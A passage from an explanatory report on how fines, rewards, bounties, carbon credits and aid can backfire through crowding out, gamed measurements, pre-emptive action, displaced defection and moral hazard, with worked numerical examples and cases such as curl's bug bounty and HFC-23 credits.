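Abatayo and Lynham (2016), in *Endogenous vs. exogenous regulations in the commons*, ran a laboratory experiment in which some groups chose their own rules for using a shared resource and others had the same rules imposed on them. Both kinds of group extracted the same amount. Weak external rules also made no difference compared with no rules, once the researchers controlled for a possible confounding factor. Groups that could talk and choose their own rules did behave differently from groups that had rules imposed on them and could not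 talk. Talking may therefore explain much of what people have credited to self-government. Villagers with years of experience managing a real forest may still respond to outside control differently from people in a laboratory.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that Cardenas later found the opposite of crowding out in a similar game with Colombian villagers. Without a fine, the villagers took 44 percent less of the resource than selfish players would have. With a small fine, they took 55 percent less than selfish players facing the same fine would have. A larger fine had almost no further effect. Cardenas thought the fine reminded people that their choices affected everyone. The experiment suggests that even a weak fine can strengthen a social motive, an effect called *crowding in*, if people take it as such a reminder.

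### Fines that show distrust

People may also care what a fine reveals about the person who imposes it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach in which one German student, the investor, sent money to another, the trustee. The experimenters tripled the money, and the trustee decided how much to send back. The investor named the amount he or she hoped to get back and, in one version of the game, could threaten to fine a trustee who returned less.

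For any given investment, trustees returned less when the investor threatened a fine, and more when the investor could have threatened one but chose not to. There was no fine in the second case, so money cannot explain the larger returns, and the trustees were presumably responding to a sign of trust. Only a third of investors chose not to threaten a fine, and they earned 50 percent more than those who did.

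People who feel distrusted may retaliate as well as withdraw goodwill. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days a year, after which it would dock pay. Ten times as many firefighters as the year before called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year they took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think that many of the firefighters were angry, and retaliation would explain why they chose holidays. But some may have come to see the fifteen days as an entitlement.

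Even a friendly reward can weaken the motive to help. In an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello, children under two readily helped an adult reach an object, but their rate of helping fell by 40 percent after they received a toy for helping. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that the reward made helping feel less like the child's own choice. Insult or distrust is a less likely explanation, since it is hard to see either in a toy.

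### What happens when the sanction ends

When everyone faces a fine for defecting, cooperation is weak evidence of good character. People may start to think that others cooperate only because they have to, and this belief can outlast the fine.

A model by Hwang and Bowles shows how such a belief could spread. Suppose that 60 percent of a population is civic-minded, and that people tend to copy whichever attitude seems more common. If the incentive leads observers to attribute a quarter of the civic-minded people's generosity to money, only 45 percent of the population appears civic-minded. Conformity, which would otherwise spread civic-mindedness, then reduces it. The incentive still rewards cooperation directly, so the final result depends on which effect is stronger.

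In *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder and colleagues (2006) introduced a sanction on defection and then removed it. In three experiments, people who had experienced the sanction trusted their fellow group members less than people who had not. In particular, they were less confident that the others wanted to cooperate for their own reasons. The sanction also reduced cooperation, but only when trust had been high at the start. The model of crowding out predicts this, because a sanction can't reduce trust much in a group that has little of it.

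Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*, found a larger effect in the first of two experiments. They put 160 students in Hong Kong into groups of four, and in every round each student divided 10 points between a personal and a joint account. For five rounds, some groups had a bonus for the highest contributor and others had a penalty for anyone who gave less than five points. When the bonus or penalty ended, average contributions in these groups fell from 5.55 to 3.86 points. Groups that never had either contributed an average of 5.34 points at that stage.

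In the second experiment, 128 participants at an American university decided how many of their ten daily hours to give to a group project over three simulated working weeks.

| Hours given per day | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or penalty in week 2 only | 4.45 | 6.04 | 3.07 |
| Moral appeal at the start of week 2 | 5.34 | 6.28 | 5.01 |
| Neither | 4.89 | 4.58 | 3.03 |

Here cooperation fell sharply after the reward or penalty ended, but only to the level of the groups that had never had one. Over the last two weeks combined, the groups with a reward or penalty gave 4.6 hours a day and the untreated groups gave 3.8. The temporary incentive was therefore better than no incentive, even though people trusted each other less after it. The moral appeal worked best, but only eight groups received it, and their difference from the untreated groups in week 3 could be due to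 chance.

A drop in cooperation after an incentive is removed is poor evidence of crowding out unless the study also includes a group that never had the incentive. Researchers need the same comparison when they switch off a learned planner.

Lower trust can also make a sanction hard to abolish. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, asked 124 students in Leiden to play a public goods game with or without a fine on the chips they kept for themselves. Chips were worth more in the version with the fine, so that the final payoffs were identical. Students who had played without the fine mostly did not want one unless they heard that their group had failed. Students who had played with it wanted to keep it whether the group had succeeded or failed. The fine also made people more pessimistic about the group's prospects. A sanction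 can therefore create demand for itself, and its continued popularity is weak evidence that the group needs it.

### When members punish each other

Groups can also discipline their own members, but Yamagishi argued in *Unintended Consequences of Some Solutions to Social Dilemmas* (1989) that this often starts a cycle of mutual punishment, because a strategic action in a social dilemma also affects people other than its target.

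Suppose that in the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2, Ana refuses to contribute and Ben responds by withholding his own dollar in the next round. This costs Ana 50 cents, but it also costs the other two players 50 cents each. They see Ben defect and may not know or care that he meant to punish Ana. If they respond by withholding their own contributions, Ana's refusal will have ended cooperation in the whole group.

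Fining one person avoids this spillover, but people who can fine defectors can usually fine cooperators too. They may do so out of revenge, or because they dislike someone whose generosity makes them look bad. Researchers call punishing cooperators *antisocial punishment*, and a 2008 cross-country study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter made it widely known.

Antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to cooperate even if fines are large, because the incentive depends on the difference between the fines that defectors and cooperators can expect. If a fine of 3 falls on 60 percent of defectors and 50 percent of cooperators, the incentive to cooperate is 3 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 0.3. An incentive that small made things worse in the earlier example of categorical crowding out, and the group also bears the cost of all the fines.

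The 2008 study used the same game in 16 groups of participants around the world. In each game, four players contributed to a public good for ten rounds and could pay to reduce each other's earnings. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, lists the effect for each place as a *standardised difference*, which is the change in average cooperation divided by the typical spread between participants. Punishment raised cooperation by 2.14 in Australia, 1.36 in the United States and 1.23 in China, but by only 0.39 in Russia and 0.33 in Turkey. The figures for Ukraine, Oman, Saudi Arabia and Greece ranged from 0.08 to −0.16. None of the four was clearly different from zero, so the data do not show that punishment raised or lowered cooperation in those places. The samples were small, with 44 participants in Greece and 48 in Saudi Arabia, so they are weak evidence about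 whole countries.

### When crowding out is likely

In 2011, Balliet and colleagues combined 187 effects of punishments and rewards from experiments on social dilemmas. On average, punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards raised it by 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance. If cooperation follows a bell curve, 0.70 means that the average person facing punishment cooperated more than about three quarters of those who did not. The researchers found no sign that journals had inflated the average by leaving out disappointing results.

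Incentives usually increase cooperation while they last, so a planner needs a particular reason to expect them to backfire. They can increase cooperation even if they often crowd out social motives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found crowding out more often than crowding in among the 50 experiments they reviewed. They add that these experiments deliberately used situations in which people had social motives to lose, so the results are weak evidence about, for example, shopping.

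Crowding out is most likely to do harm where many people already cooperate without being paid or threatened. Three studies that measured people's social motives separately found that incentives crowded out these motives more in people who had stronger ones to begin with. A fine on littering may therefore do more good at a motorway rest stop than in a village where neighbours already keep the streets clean.

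Small or poorly enforced penalties are riskier than large and reliable ones. Some of the clearest negative results in the meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues come from Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiments, where sanctions lowered cooperation by as much as 0.67. Balliet and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that a sanction can turn an ethical decision into a business decision. They think such drawbacks need not matter if a sanction is strong and impossible to escape, but note that this is often impractical. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) found in *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas* that a sanction may harm the group if people can switch to another form of defection.

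Many of these negative results come from hypothetical decisions, which the surveys by Metcalf and colleagues also used. In the meta-analysis, punishment raised cooperation by 0.31 in hypothetical decisions and by 0.74 when participants played for money, so it is less likely that the surveys found fines effective merely because the decisions were hypothetical.

The motives of whoever imposes the incentive also seem to matter. Punishment had a larger effect on cooperation when it cost the punisher something (0.78) than when it was free (0.52), and the gap was wider for rewards (0.97 when they cost the giver something, 0.32 when they were free). Balliet and colleagues suggest that people who pay to enforce cooperation show that they care about the group. If this is right, an automatic fine lacks that advantage. But a program that applies one formula to everyone gives people little reason to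 feel singled out for distrust.

A planner who suspects crowding out should try more than one size of incentive, because a small fine may backfire even when a larger one would work. The centres in Haifa all set the fine at 10 shekels, so the experiment does not show how large a fine would have been needed to get more parents to come on time.

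## Rewards and rules whose conditions people can manipulate

A fine or reward can also go wrong without changing people's motives. Most interventions depend on a condition that the planner can measure, such as the number of dead rats, last month's electricity use or the presence of a protected bird. People sometimes find it easier to change the measured condition than to change what the planner cares about.

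Suppose a planner pays r for each unit of measured improvement. Producing a genuine unit costs a person g, and faking one in the measurement costs f. A selfish person fakes units whenever f is less than both r and g. If g is 5 and f is 2, a reward of 1 is too small to change what the person does, while a reward of 3 makes faking profitable. A reward of 10 would cover the cost of genuine improvement, but the person would still fake units because that earns a profit of 8 instead of 5, so the planner would pay more for the same fakes. To get genuine improvement, the planner has to make faking cost more than improving or reward something else.

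Amazon, for example, ranked its software developers by how heavily they used AI tools, and many responded by giving an AI agent trivial tasks. This wasted computing time but did little other damage. Manipulation causes a backfire when it makes the original problem worse, as when players in the alternating-bonus example defect on schedule or drivers create a shortage to trigger surge prices.

### Bounties on pests

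The best-known example of a reward backfiring in this way probably never happened. In the usual story, the British government in Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. When the government found out and ended the bounty, the breeders released their snakes, leaving more wild cobras than before. The economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001.

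In 2025 the Friends of Snakes Society, a conservation group, looked for evidence that people had bred cobras to collect bounties and found no record from the time of any breeding operation or prosecution. It traced the story to an 1873 newspaper article that reported only an allegation. The Bombay Natural History Society investigated the rumours in 1887 and concluded that breeding cobras in captivity was very unlikely. The authorities in Madras cut their snake bounty in 1873 because of its cost, not because of fraud.

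The mechanism is still possible for animals that are easier to breed. Breeding is profitable if the bounty b exceeds the cost k of raising an animal, and it earns more than hunting if k is below the cost s of catching a wild one. Suppose b is 10, k is 6 and s starts at 4. Hunting then earns 6 per animal and breeding earns 4, so people hunt. As wild animals become scarce, s rises. Once it passes 6, anyone with time for only one of the two activities switches to breeding, and the wild population stops falling. If the breeders release their stock when the bounty ends, the population can end up larger than at the start.

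A bounty just below 6 would have kept people hunting until almost the same point without making breeding profitable. The planner can therefore prevent breeding by keeping the bounty b below k, even though a larger bounty looks more effective in its first months.

In 1902, during an epidemic of bubonic plague, the French colonial government of Hanoi paid people one cent for each rat they caught and accepted a severed tail as proof. Officials then noticed live rats without tails. The catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, the historian Michael Vann, who wrote a book about the hunt, describes it as a case of supposedly powerless people outwitting the powerful.

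Catchers earn one cent per tail whether they kill the rat or release it. If they release it, they may later catch some of its young, so releasing it is more profitable unless other catchers will get them all. Requiring the whole body would have removed this option, though people could still have bred rats. The tailless rats show that people manipulated the bounty, but not that it backfired, because catchers may also have killed enough rats to outweigh the extra breeding.

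A bounty can also increase a pest population without much cheating. In 2007 and 2008, the US Army post at Fort Benning in Georgia paid hunters $40 for each feral pig tail, and the number of pigs rose. According to some reports, people bought tails from meat processors and sold them to the Army at a profit. But a detailed study found that other responses to the bounty mattered more. Hunters put out food to attract pigs, and the extra food made the pigs more fertile and helped more of their young survive. Hunters also preferred to shoot large males as trophies, which did little to slow breeding because each remaining male could mate with many females. Checking where the tails came from would not have solved either problem. The Army could instead have restricted baiting and paid more for females.

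### Invented software flaws

Outsiders can't easily add flaws to someone else's software, but they can report flaws that don't exist. curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, and in April 2019 its maintainers began to pay a bounty for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes the scheme in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). He was proud of the bounty, which had uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and cost over $100,000.

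The trouble began in the second half of 2024 and became much worse in 2025, when the maintainers received a flood of AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. The share of reports that described a real security flaw fell from more than 15 percent in earlier years to less than 5 percent in 2025. The maintainers had to read more than twenty reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven.

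The maintainers paid for confirmed flaws, so inventing one did not earn money by itself, but it did get their attention for free. If a report takes effort worth c to write and has a chance q of earning the bounty b, a selfish person sends it when qb exceeds c, however long the maintainers will spend checking it. curl's average reward was about $1,150, so a report with a one-in-twenty chance of success was worth almost $60. That is too little for a day's careful work but plenty for ten minutes with an AI model.

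If reporters lost a deposit d when they were wrong, the condition would become qb > c + (1 − q)d. With a $100 deposit, someone submitting a report with a one-in-twenty chance of being right would lose about $37 on average, even if the report took no time to write. Someone submitting a report with an even chance would still earn $525 on average. Stenberg considered a simpler idea, an entry fee for reporters, but decided against it for now. International payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

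Curl's maintainers instead stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, they wrote that the prospect of a reward had tempted people to report invented flaws and had overloaded the team. But the bounty can't fully explain the rise in curl's reports, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties, and the number of reports they received stayed flat or fell slightly.

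Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that the number of reports had dropped substantially since the bounty ended. But the maintainers had switched to a different reporting site at the same time, which may have caused the drop. They returned to the old site, HackerOne, on March 1. The table combines the earlier figures with ones Stenberg gave on daniel.haxx.se later in the spring.

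| Period | Bounty | Number of reports (2024 = 1) | Share that described a real security flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | 1 | 15–16% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than 2 | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | 4–5 | 15–16% |

After the bounty ended, reports came back at twice the earlier volume, and most were now good. This suggests that money had not been the main reason for the earlier flood of reports. Almost all of the reporters seemed to be using AI, and maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Better AI tools are therefore the likelier cause of the increase in 2026. Ending the bounty may still have driven away people who invented flaws for money, but better tools could also explain the rise in quality.

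Even good reports can overwhelm a small team. Curl's maintainers accepted no reports in July 2026. In October, as Stenberg explained on daniel.haxx.se, they began asking people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg also asks reporters for a short program that reproduces the flaw. This moves some of the checking from the maintainers to the reporter and makes an invented flaw harder to pass off as real. Code contributions had caused less trouble for a similar reason, since about 200 automated tests reject poor ones before a human has to look at them.

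### Inflated baselines

A planner who pays people to reduce something has to estimate the *baseline*, which is how much of it there would have been without the payment. If the baseline is B, the actual amount is e and the price per unit is p, the payment is p(B − e), so people can earn as much by raising B as by lowering e.

Electricity companies use such formulas in *demand response*, which pays customers to use less power during shortages. Suppose power costs 10 cents a unit, and a program sets a factory's baseline at its average use over ten ordinary days, then pays 50 cents for each unit below that baseline on shortage days. If the factory wastes 100 extra units on each of the ten days, it spends $100 on 1,000 units it doesn't need and raises its baseline by 100 units. It then earns $50 on every shortage day without reducing its normal use. Overall, it loses money if there is only one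 shortage day, but makes a $50 profit if there are three.

In general, inflating the baseline is profitable when mp > nc, where m is the number of shortage days the baseline covers, p is the payment per unit of measured reduction, n is the number of days used to set the baseline, and c is the cost of using an extra unit. Meter readings look the same whether a factory is wasting power or filling a large order, so a program that relies on them will pay in both cases.

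c can be very low for customers who generate some of their own power, because they save fuel when they turn down their generators and buy more from the grid. If the fuel saved is worth 7 cents a unit, c falls from 10 cents to 3, and a single shortage day makes inflating the baseline profitable. In 2013 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission penalised two paper mills in Maine that it accused of inflating their baselines in this way.

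To remove the incentive, the planner can calculate a factory's baseline from the use of similar customers, ideally ones chosen at random not to take part, so that the factory's own use no longer affects it. Calculating the baseline from more days of the factory's own use only makes the baseline more expensive to inflate, and inflating it may become profitable again if shortages are frequent.

Carbon markets created a similar incentive on a much larger scale. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, chemical plants could destroy the gas and sell credits for the emissions they prevented. Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* puts the warming effect of HFC-23 at 12,000 times that of carbon dioxide over 20 years. At that rate, destroying a tonne would earn 12,000 credits.

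Destroying HFC-23 cost less than €1 per credit, while credits sold for more than €24 at their 2008 peak, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. Producing more of the gas to destroy it is profitable whenever a credit sells for more than the cost of making and destroying the gas that earns it.

Suppose a plant produces 3 tonnes of HFC-23 waste for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, and a credit sells for €10. Each tonne of refrigerant brings in 360 credits and a profit of about €3,240, in addition to the refrigerant's sale price. If the plant runs its process less carefully and the waste rises to 4 tonnes per 100, it earns another €1,080 per tonne of refrigerant without making or selling more. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that income from credits could exceed the cost of producing the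 main product.

Chemical plants seem to have responded to this incentive. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* examined plants in the Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto scheme for developing countries, and found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) studied three Russian projects in a parallel scheme called Joint Implementation, which destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another potent greenhouse gas.

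Production of the waste gases rose sharply between 2008, when the credits began, and 2013. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* names two of the sites, the KCKK Polymer plant in the Kirov region and a HaloPolymer plant. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that in 2011 all three projects removed safeguards from their project documents and raised gas production to unprecedented levels.

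Kollmuss told The Daily Star (*Carbon credits like 'printing money'*) that the researchers could not prove fraud. But higher demand for the plants' main products is an unlikely explanation, since output of those products did not rise to match. It would also be a strange coincidence if three projects had technical problems in the same year they removed their safeguards.

The harm came from the credits, each of which allowed its buyer to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide, and not from the extra gas, which the plants destroyed. Suppose a plant would have emitted gas equivalent to 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it destroys this gas and sells 100 credits, the buyers emit 100 tonnes more and total emissions stay the same. The scheme is still useful, because the reduction happens where it is cheapest. But if the plant produces and destroys the equivalent of 150 tonnes, it sells 150 credits, and total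 emissions rise by 50 tonnes. Because the scheme's direct effect on total emissions is zero, producing even a little extra gas to earn credits makes the scheme increase them.

Some plants can inflate their claims without the whole scheme issuing too many credits. A study by Resources for the Future, a US research institute, examined the 19 HFC-23 projects in the Clean Development Mechanism. According to Carbon Pulse, some had raised refrigerant production from 2001 to 2004, the years used to set their baselines, and received far too many credits. Others received too few, and the two errors may have cancelled out. This weakens the case that HFC-23 credits raised total emissions in developing countries, though it does not make the inflated claims harmless.

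Joint Implementation did worse overall. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) concluded that about three-quarters of its credits probably did not represent additional reductions, and estimated that the scheme may have raised global emissions by 600 million tonnes. Much of this does not require manipulation, because a project that would have gone ahead anyway earns undeserved credits even if its owner is honest.

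The simplest remedy for HFC-23 is to cap the amount of gas that can earn credits at the level produced before the scheme, so that extra gas earns nothing. A cap works only if the plants did not know about the scheme in the years used to set it, since a plant that expects a cap has a reason to raise its production early. Governments could also pay plants little more than the cost of destroying the gas, or require them to destroy it. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

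### Acting before a rule arrives

People who expect a ban have a similar reason to act early. Suppose a landowner can earn 100 by felling some trees now, or let them grow and earn an amount later that is worth 110 today. With no ban expected, the owner waits. If a ban has probability z of arriving before the trees are ready, waiting is worth 110(1 − z). This is less than 100 when z exceeds about 9 percent, so even a fairly unlikely ban can cause early felling.

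*The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) gives the red-cockaded woodpecker as an example. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 restricted how owners could use land where the bird had settled. In North Carolina and elsewhere, landowners cut down suitable trees before the woodpeckers could move in, so the protected species lost habitat. A promise that new woodpeckers would bring no new restrictions would have removed this reason to cut down the trees.

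It is less clear that fishers would respond the same way. Fishers who leave fish in the sea for next year have no guarantee of catching them, so they have little reason to wait even without a ban. And if they already fish until the last trip barely covers its costs, news of a ban does not make another trip profitable.

McDermott and colleagues tested this with satellite data on fishing around the Phoenix Islands in the central Pacific. The islands belong to Kiribati, which closed an area of sea about the size of California to all commercial fishing on January 1, 2015. Online searches about a possible closure first appeared in September 2013. The researchers compared fishing around the Phoenix Islands with fishing around Kiribati's other two island groups, which are at least 500 kilometres away and where boats catch mostly the same kinds of tuna.

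Fishing trends in the two areas were almost identical until August 2013. Fishing then rose in the area that was due to close but not in the other, an estimated increase of 130 percent relative to the comparison area. After the closure, fishing there fell almost to zero. The extra fishing before the closure equaled the fishing that the closure prevented in its first year and a half.

In terms of total fishing, the early surge would have reduced the ban's benefit without making it backfire. The ban had already lasted two years by the end of 2016, when the data stop, so it had prevented more fishing than it had caused. It could still have backfired if the surge pushed a fish stock too low to recover. McDermott and colleagues raise this possibility but had no direct measurements of the stocks. Kiribati has since reopened the area, according to *Reopening US Pacific marine monuments does not threaten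 pelagic ecosystems*, a SeafoodSource opinion piece in favour of fishing access.

McDermott and colleagues suggest several reasons why boats might have benefited from fishing early. Kiribati limited access to its waters, partly by selling a fixed number of fishing days, so the boats with access faced less competition. Fleets that knew the area well may also have had it largely to themselves. This would explain why each fleet's extra fishing was roughly proportional to how much it had fished there before.

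Other researchers doubt that the closure caused the surge. Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, attribute it to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. They note that fishing also surged in the waters of several other countries and on the high seas, where no ban was coming. McDermott and colleagues found that their result stayed the same when they adjusted for sea temperature, but temperature may not capture everything that makes tuna move. The comparison with Kiribati's other islands is valid only if the El Niño affected fishing equally in both areas.

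Fishing can also surge before a closure for unrelated reasons. Tuna boats fished in the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts Marine National Monument, off the coast of New England, in the two months between the announcement of its closure in 2016 and the closure itself. None had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* found that fishing rose just as much in nearby waters that stayed open, because conditions were good throughout the area that autumn.

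The evidence that people rush to act before a ban is therefore better on land than at sea. McDermott and colleagues estimate that expanding reserves to 30 percent of the ocean could temporarily raise the share of overfished stocks from 65 to 72 percent. They assume that boats everywhere would respond as they believe boats did around the Phoenix Islands, so their estimate is no more reliable than the evidence from that one disputed case.

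McDermott and colleagues recommend shortening the time between the first plans for a reserve and its closure. This leaves less time for consultation, and some people can act with very little warning. In 2017, the owners of a historic building in Bristol destroyed a 400-year-old ceiling the day before officials were due to visit and consider protecting it. A temporary cap on fishing may work better. If each boat may fish no more than its past average from the day of the announcement, the government can consult for as long as it likes without giving anyone time to fish more before the closure.

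### Switching to another way to defect

A rule against one form of defection gives people a reason to look for another. In the first section's example of disguised defection, a fine backfired because players paid to hide what they were doing. People can also defect openly in ways the rule does not cover.

Mulder and colleagues tested sanctions in a 2006 experiment using what they call a *social trilemma*, a social dilemma with a second way to defect. In an ordinary dilemma, a sanction on defection increased cooperation and made the group better off. In the trilemma, the sanction failed because some people switched to the unsanctioned form of defection. They did so especially when they did not expect other members to cooperate, and in that case the sanction left the group worse off.

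An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A factory can treat its waste, dump it in a river or burn it. The table gives the factory's gain from each choice, compared with treatment, and the harm to everyone else.

| Choice | Gain to the factory | Harm to others | Effect on social welfare | Factory's gain with a fine of 2 on dumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
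| Dump | 1 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Burn | 0.5 | 5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |

Without a fine, the factory dumps its waste. Any dumping fine above 0.5 makes it burn the waste instead, and welfare falls by 2.5. Raising the fine further does not help, because burning remains more profitable than treatment.

Some factory owners would respond to the fine by treating their waste, perhaps because they care about the neighbours or expect other owners to do the same. Each of them raises welfare by 2, so the fine raises total welfare if more than five-ninths of those who stop dumping choose treatment. Expectations may have mattered so much in the experiment because people who think others will cooperate have more reason to cooperate themselves when one way to defect becomes expensive.

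A 2021 US law, for example, tightened the rules on sesame, an allergen, and companies then had to keep traces of it out of products that were not supposed to contain any. Many found it simpler and cheaper to add sesame to the recipe and print it on the label. People with a sesame allergy now have clearer labels but fewer foods they can eat. Whether the law backfired depends on how much the better labels reduced allergic reactions.

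Defection can also move elsewhere. According to the SeafoodSource article, when the United States expanded its protected areas in the Pacific in 2014, the boats that had fished there moved outside and caught just as many fish. McDermott and colleagues saw little change in fishing around Kiribati's other islands after the Phoenix Islands closure, but boats could have moved to other countries' waters or the high seas. Evaluators who look only inside a reserve will count this displacement as a success.

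A planner who knows about the alternative can fine it too. In the factory example, treatment becomes the best choice if the fine is above 1 for dumping and above 0.5 for burning. If inspectors can detect dumping but not burning, it may be better not to fine dumping than to push factories into burning, which is worse. The planner could also pay more than 1 for treatment, since the factory loses this payment whether it dumps or burns. The planner then needs reliable proof that the factory treated its waste, because a false certificate may cost much less than treatment.

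## Help and protection that reduce effort and care

Help can reduce effort even when nobody cheats. If a charity tops up a family's income to the same level whatever the family earns, an extra hour of work adds nothing to that income. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for the general problem that people take less care to avoid a loss when someone else will bear part of it. Unlike crowding out, moral hazard doesn't require a change in people's motives, because the help itself makes effort or care worth less to them.

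### A helper who always prefers to help

The economist James Buchanan analysed the problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, reprinted in the Independent Review in 2025. A helper chooses whether to help, and a recipient chooses whether to work. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* gives Buchanan's payoffs, ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the helper's payoff first.

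| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| No help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Helping is the helper's dominant strategy, since it yields 4 instead of 2 if the recipient works and 3 instead of 1 if not. The recipient would work if there were no help, but does better by not working once help is certain. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the helper helps and the recipient does not work.

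This need not be a backfire. Without help, the recipient would work and both would get their third-best outcome, so both prefer the equilibrium with help. It also isn't a social dilemma in this report's sense, because the recipient gets their favourite outcome. But if the helper's only goal was to get the recipient to work, the help did backfire, since the recipient would have worked without it. According to ProMarket's account of the essay, Buchanan's helper gives to influence the recipient and gets no satisfaction from giving itself. A helper who only wants the recipient to have enough to eat may have no reason to regret helping.

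Buchanan also described a passive version, in which the helper prefers to help only someone who isn't working. This game resembles Chicken and has two equilibria, one in which the recipient works without help and another in which the recipient gets help without working. A recipient can therefore gain by making clear early on that they won't work.

Some kinds of help increase effort. Sescon imagines a farming family that works four hours a day and doesn't grow enough to eat. Food aid that just covers the shortfall leaves their hours unchanged, while more generous food aid might reduce them to two. If the family has spare land, a small tractor and some training could make eight hours worthwhile. Without the land, they might rent out the tractor and work less. In data on Philippine households, Sescon found that gifts and remittances were generally associated with shorter working hours, but with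 longer hours among people who worked a lot. Relatives may send more money to a household that has lost work, which would make help appear to reduce work more than it does.

### A sharing rule that leaves everyone with nothing

In other cases, help leaves everyone worse off. Suppose ten farmers can each produce 10 units of food, and each would give up 2 units to avoid the work, so each nets 8 alone. To protect them from hardship, a planner has them pool all their food and divide it equally. A farmer's work still adds 10 units to the pool, but the farmer gets back only 1, which doesn't make up for the effort. Each farmer therefore does better by stopping, whatever the others do. They all stop, and each nets 0.

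The farmers had no social dilemma before, because nobody's work affected anyone else. The sharing rule created one, a public goods game with ten players and a multiplier of 5. If everyone had kept working, equal sharing would have left each farmer with the same 8 as before, so the direct part of the effect is zero and the incentive part is −80.

A smaller group of four farmers could share all their food and still have reason to work, because each gets back 2.5 from their own work, which outweighs the effort. Ten farmers can instead pool only a share s of their food. A farmer who works then gets back 10(1 − s) + s, or 10 − 9s, so working is worthwhile as long as s is below 8/9.

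Pooling half of each crop would still provide a good deal of insurance. If one farmer's crop fails, the other nine put 45 units into the pool, and that farmer gets 4.5 instead of nothing. The planner went wrong by insuring people completely, when partial insurance would have kept them working.

Even under full sharing, some farmers might keep working out of a sense of duty, if they value doing their part at more than 1. The planner could also divide the food only among those who had worked, but would then have to distinguish a farmer whose crop failed from one who never planted.

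### Making help conditional

Suppose Buchanan's helper announces that only people who work will get help. A recipient who believes this gets a payoff of 3 for working and 1 for not working, so the recipient works and the helper gets 4. But if the recipient tests the threat by not working, the helper gets 1 by withholding help and 3 by helping anyway.

If we treat the ranks as amounts, we can calculate how believable the threat must be. When the recipient expects a refusal with probability p, not working yields p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, on average. Working yields 3, so it is better when p exceeds 1/3. A single refusal that permanently convinces the recipient to work lowers the helper's payoff by 2 now and raises it by 1 in every later round. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if the helper's discount factor is above 2/3.

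Buchanan called the willingness to bear this cost "strategic courage" and thought modern people had too little of it. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to his model and concludes that more altruistic helpers are less likely to show such courage. They may therefore be worse at setting conditions on their help.

Sescon describes two common remedies: announcing a rule publicly, and handing the decision to an agent instructed to follow it. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* argues that private organisations can reduce the problem with binding rules, based on the case of an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s.

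A program can be such an agent. It feels no distress when it refuses someone, and recipients can't plead with it. But its commitment is only as firm as that of the people who can override it. A program that chooses whatever is best at the moment has the same weakness as Buchanan's helper. If a recipient isn't working, the program will still help, because helping yields 3 and refusing yields 1. To avoid this, it has to follow a fixed rule or take later rounds into account.

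Firm refusals do harm when the program is wrong about who is working. Suppose it misjudges people with probability e, whether or not they work. Working then yields 3 − e on average and not working yields 1 + 3e, so people work as long as e is below one half. With an error rate of 20 percent, everyone works, so a planner who looked only at employment would think the program had worked perfectly, even though one person in five gets no help.

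### Protection that makes people less careful

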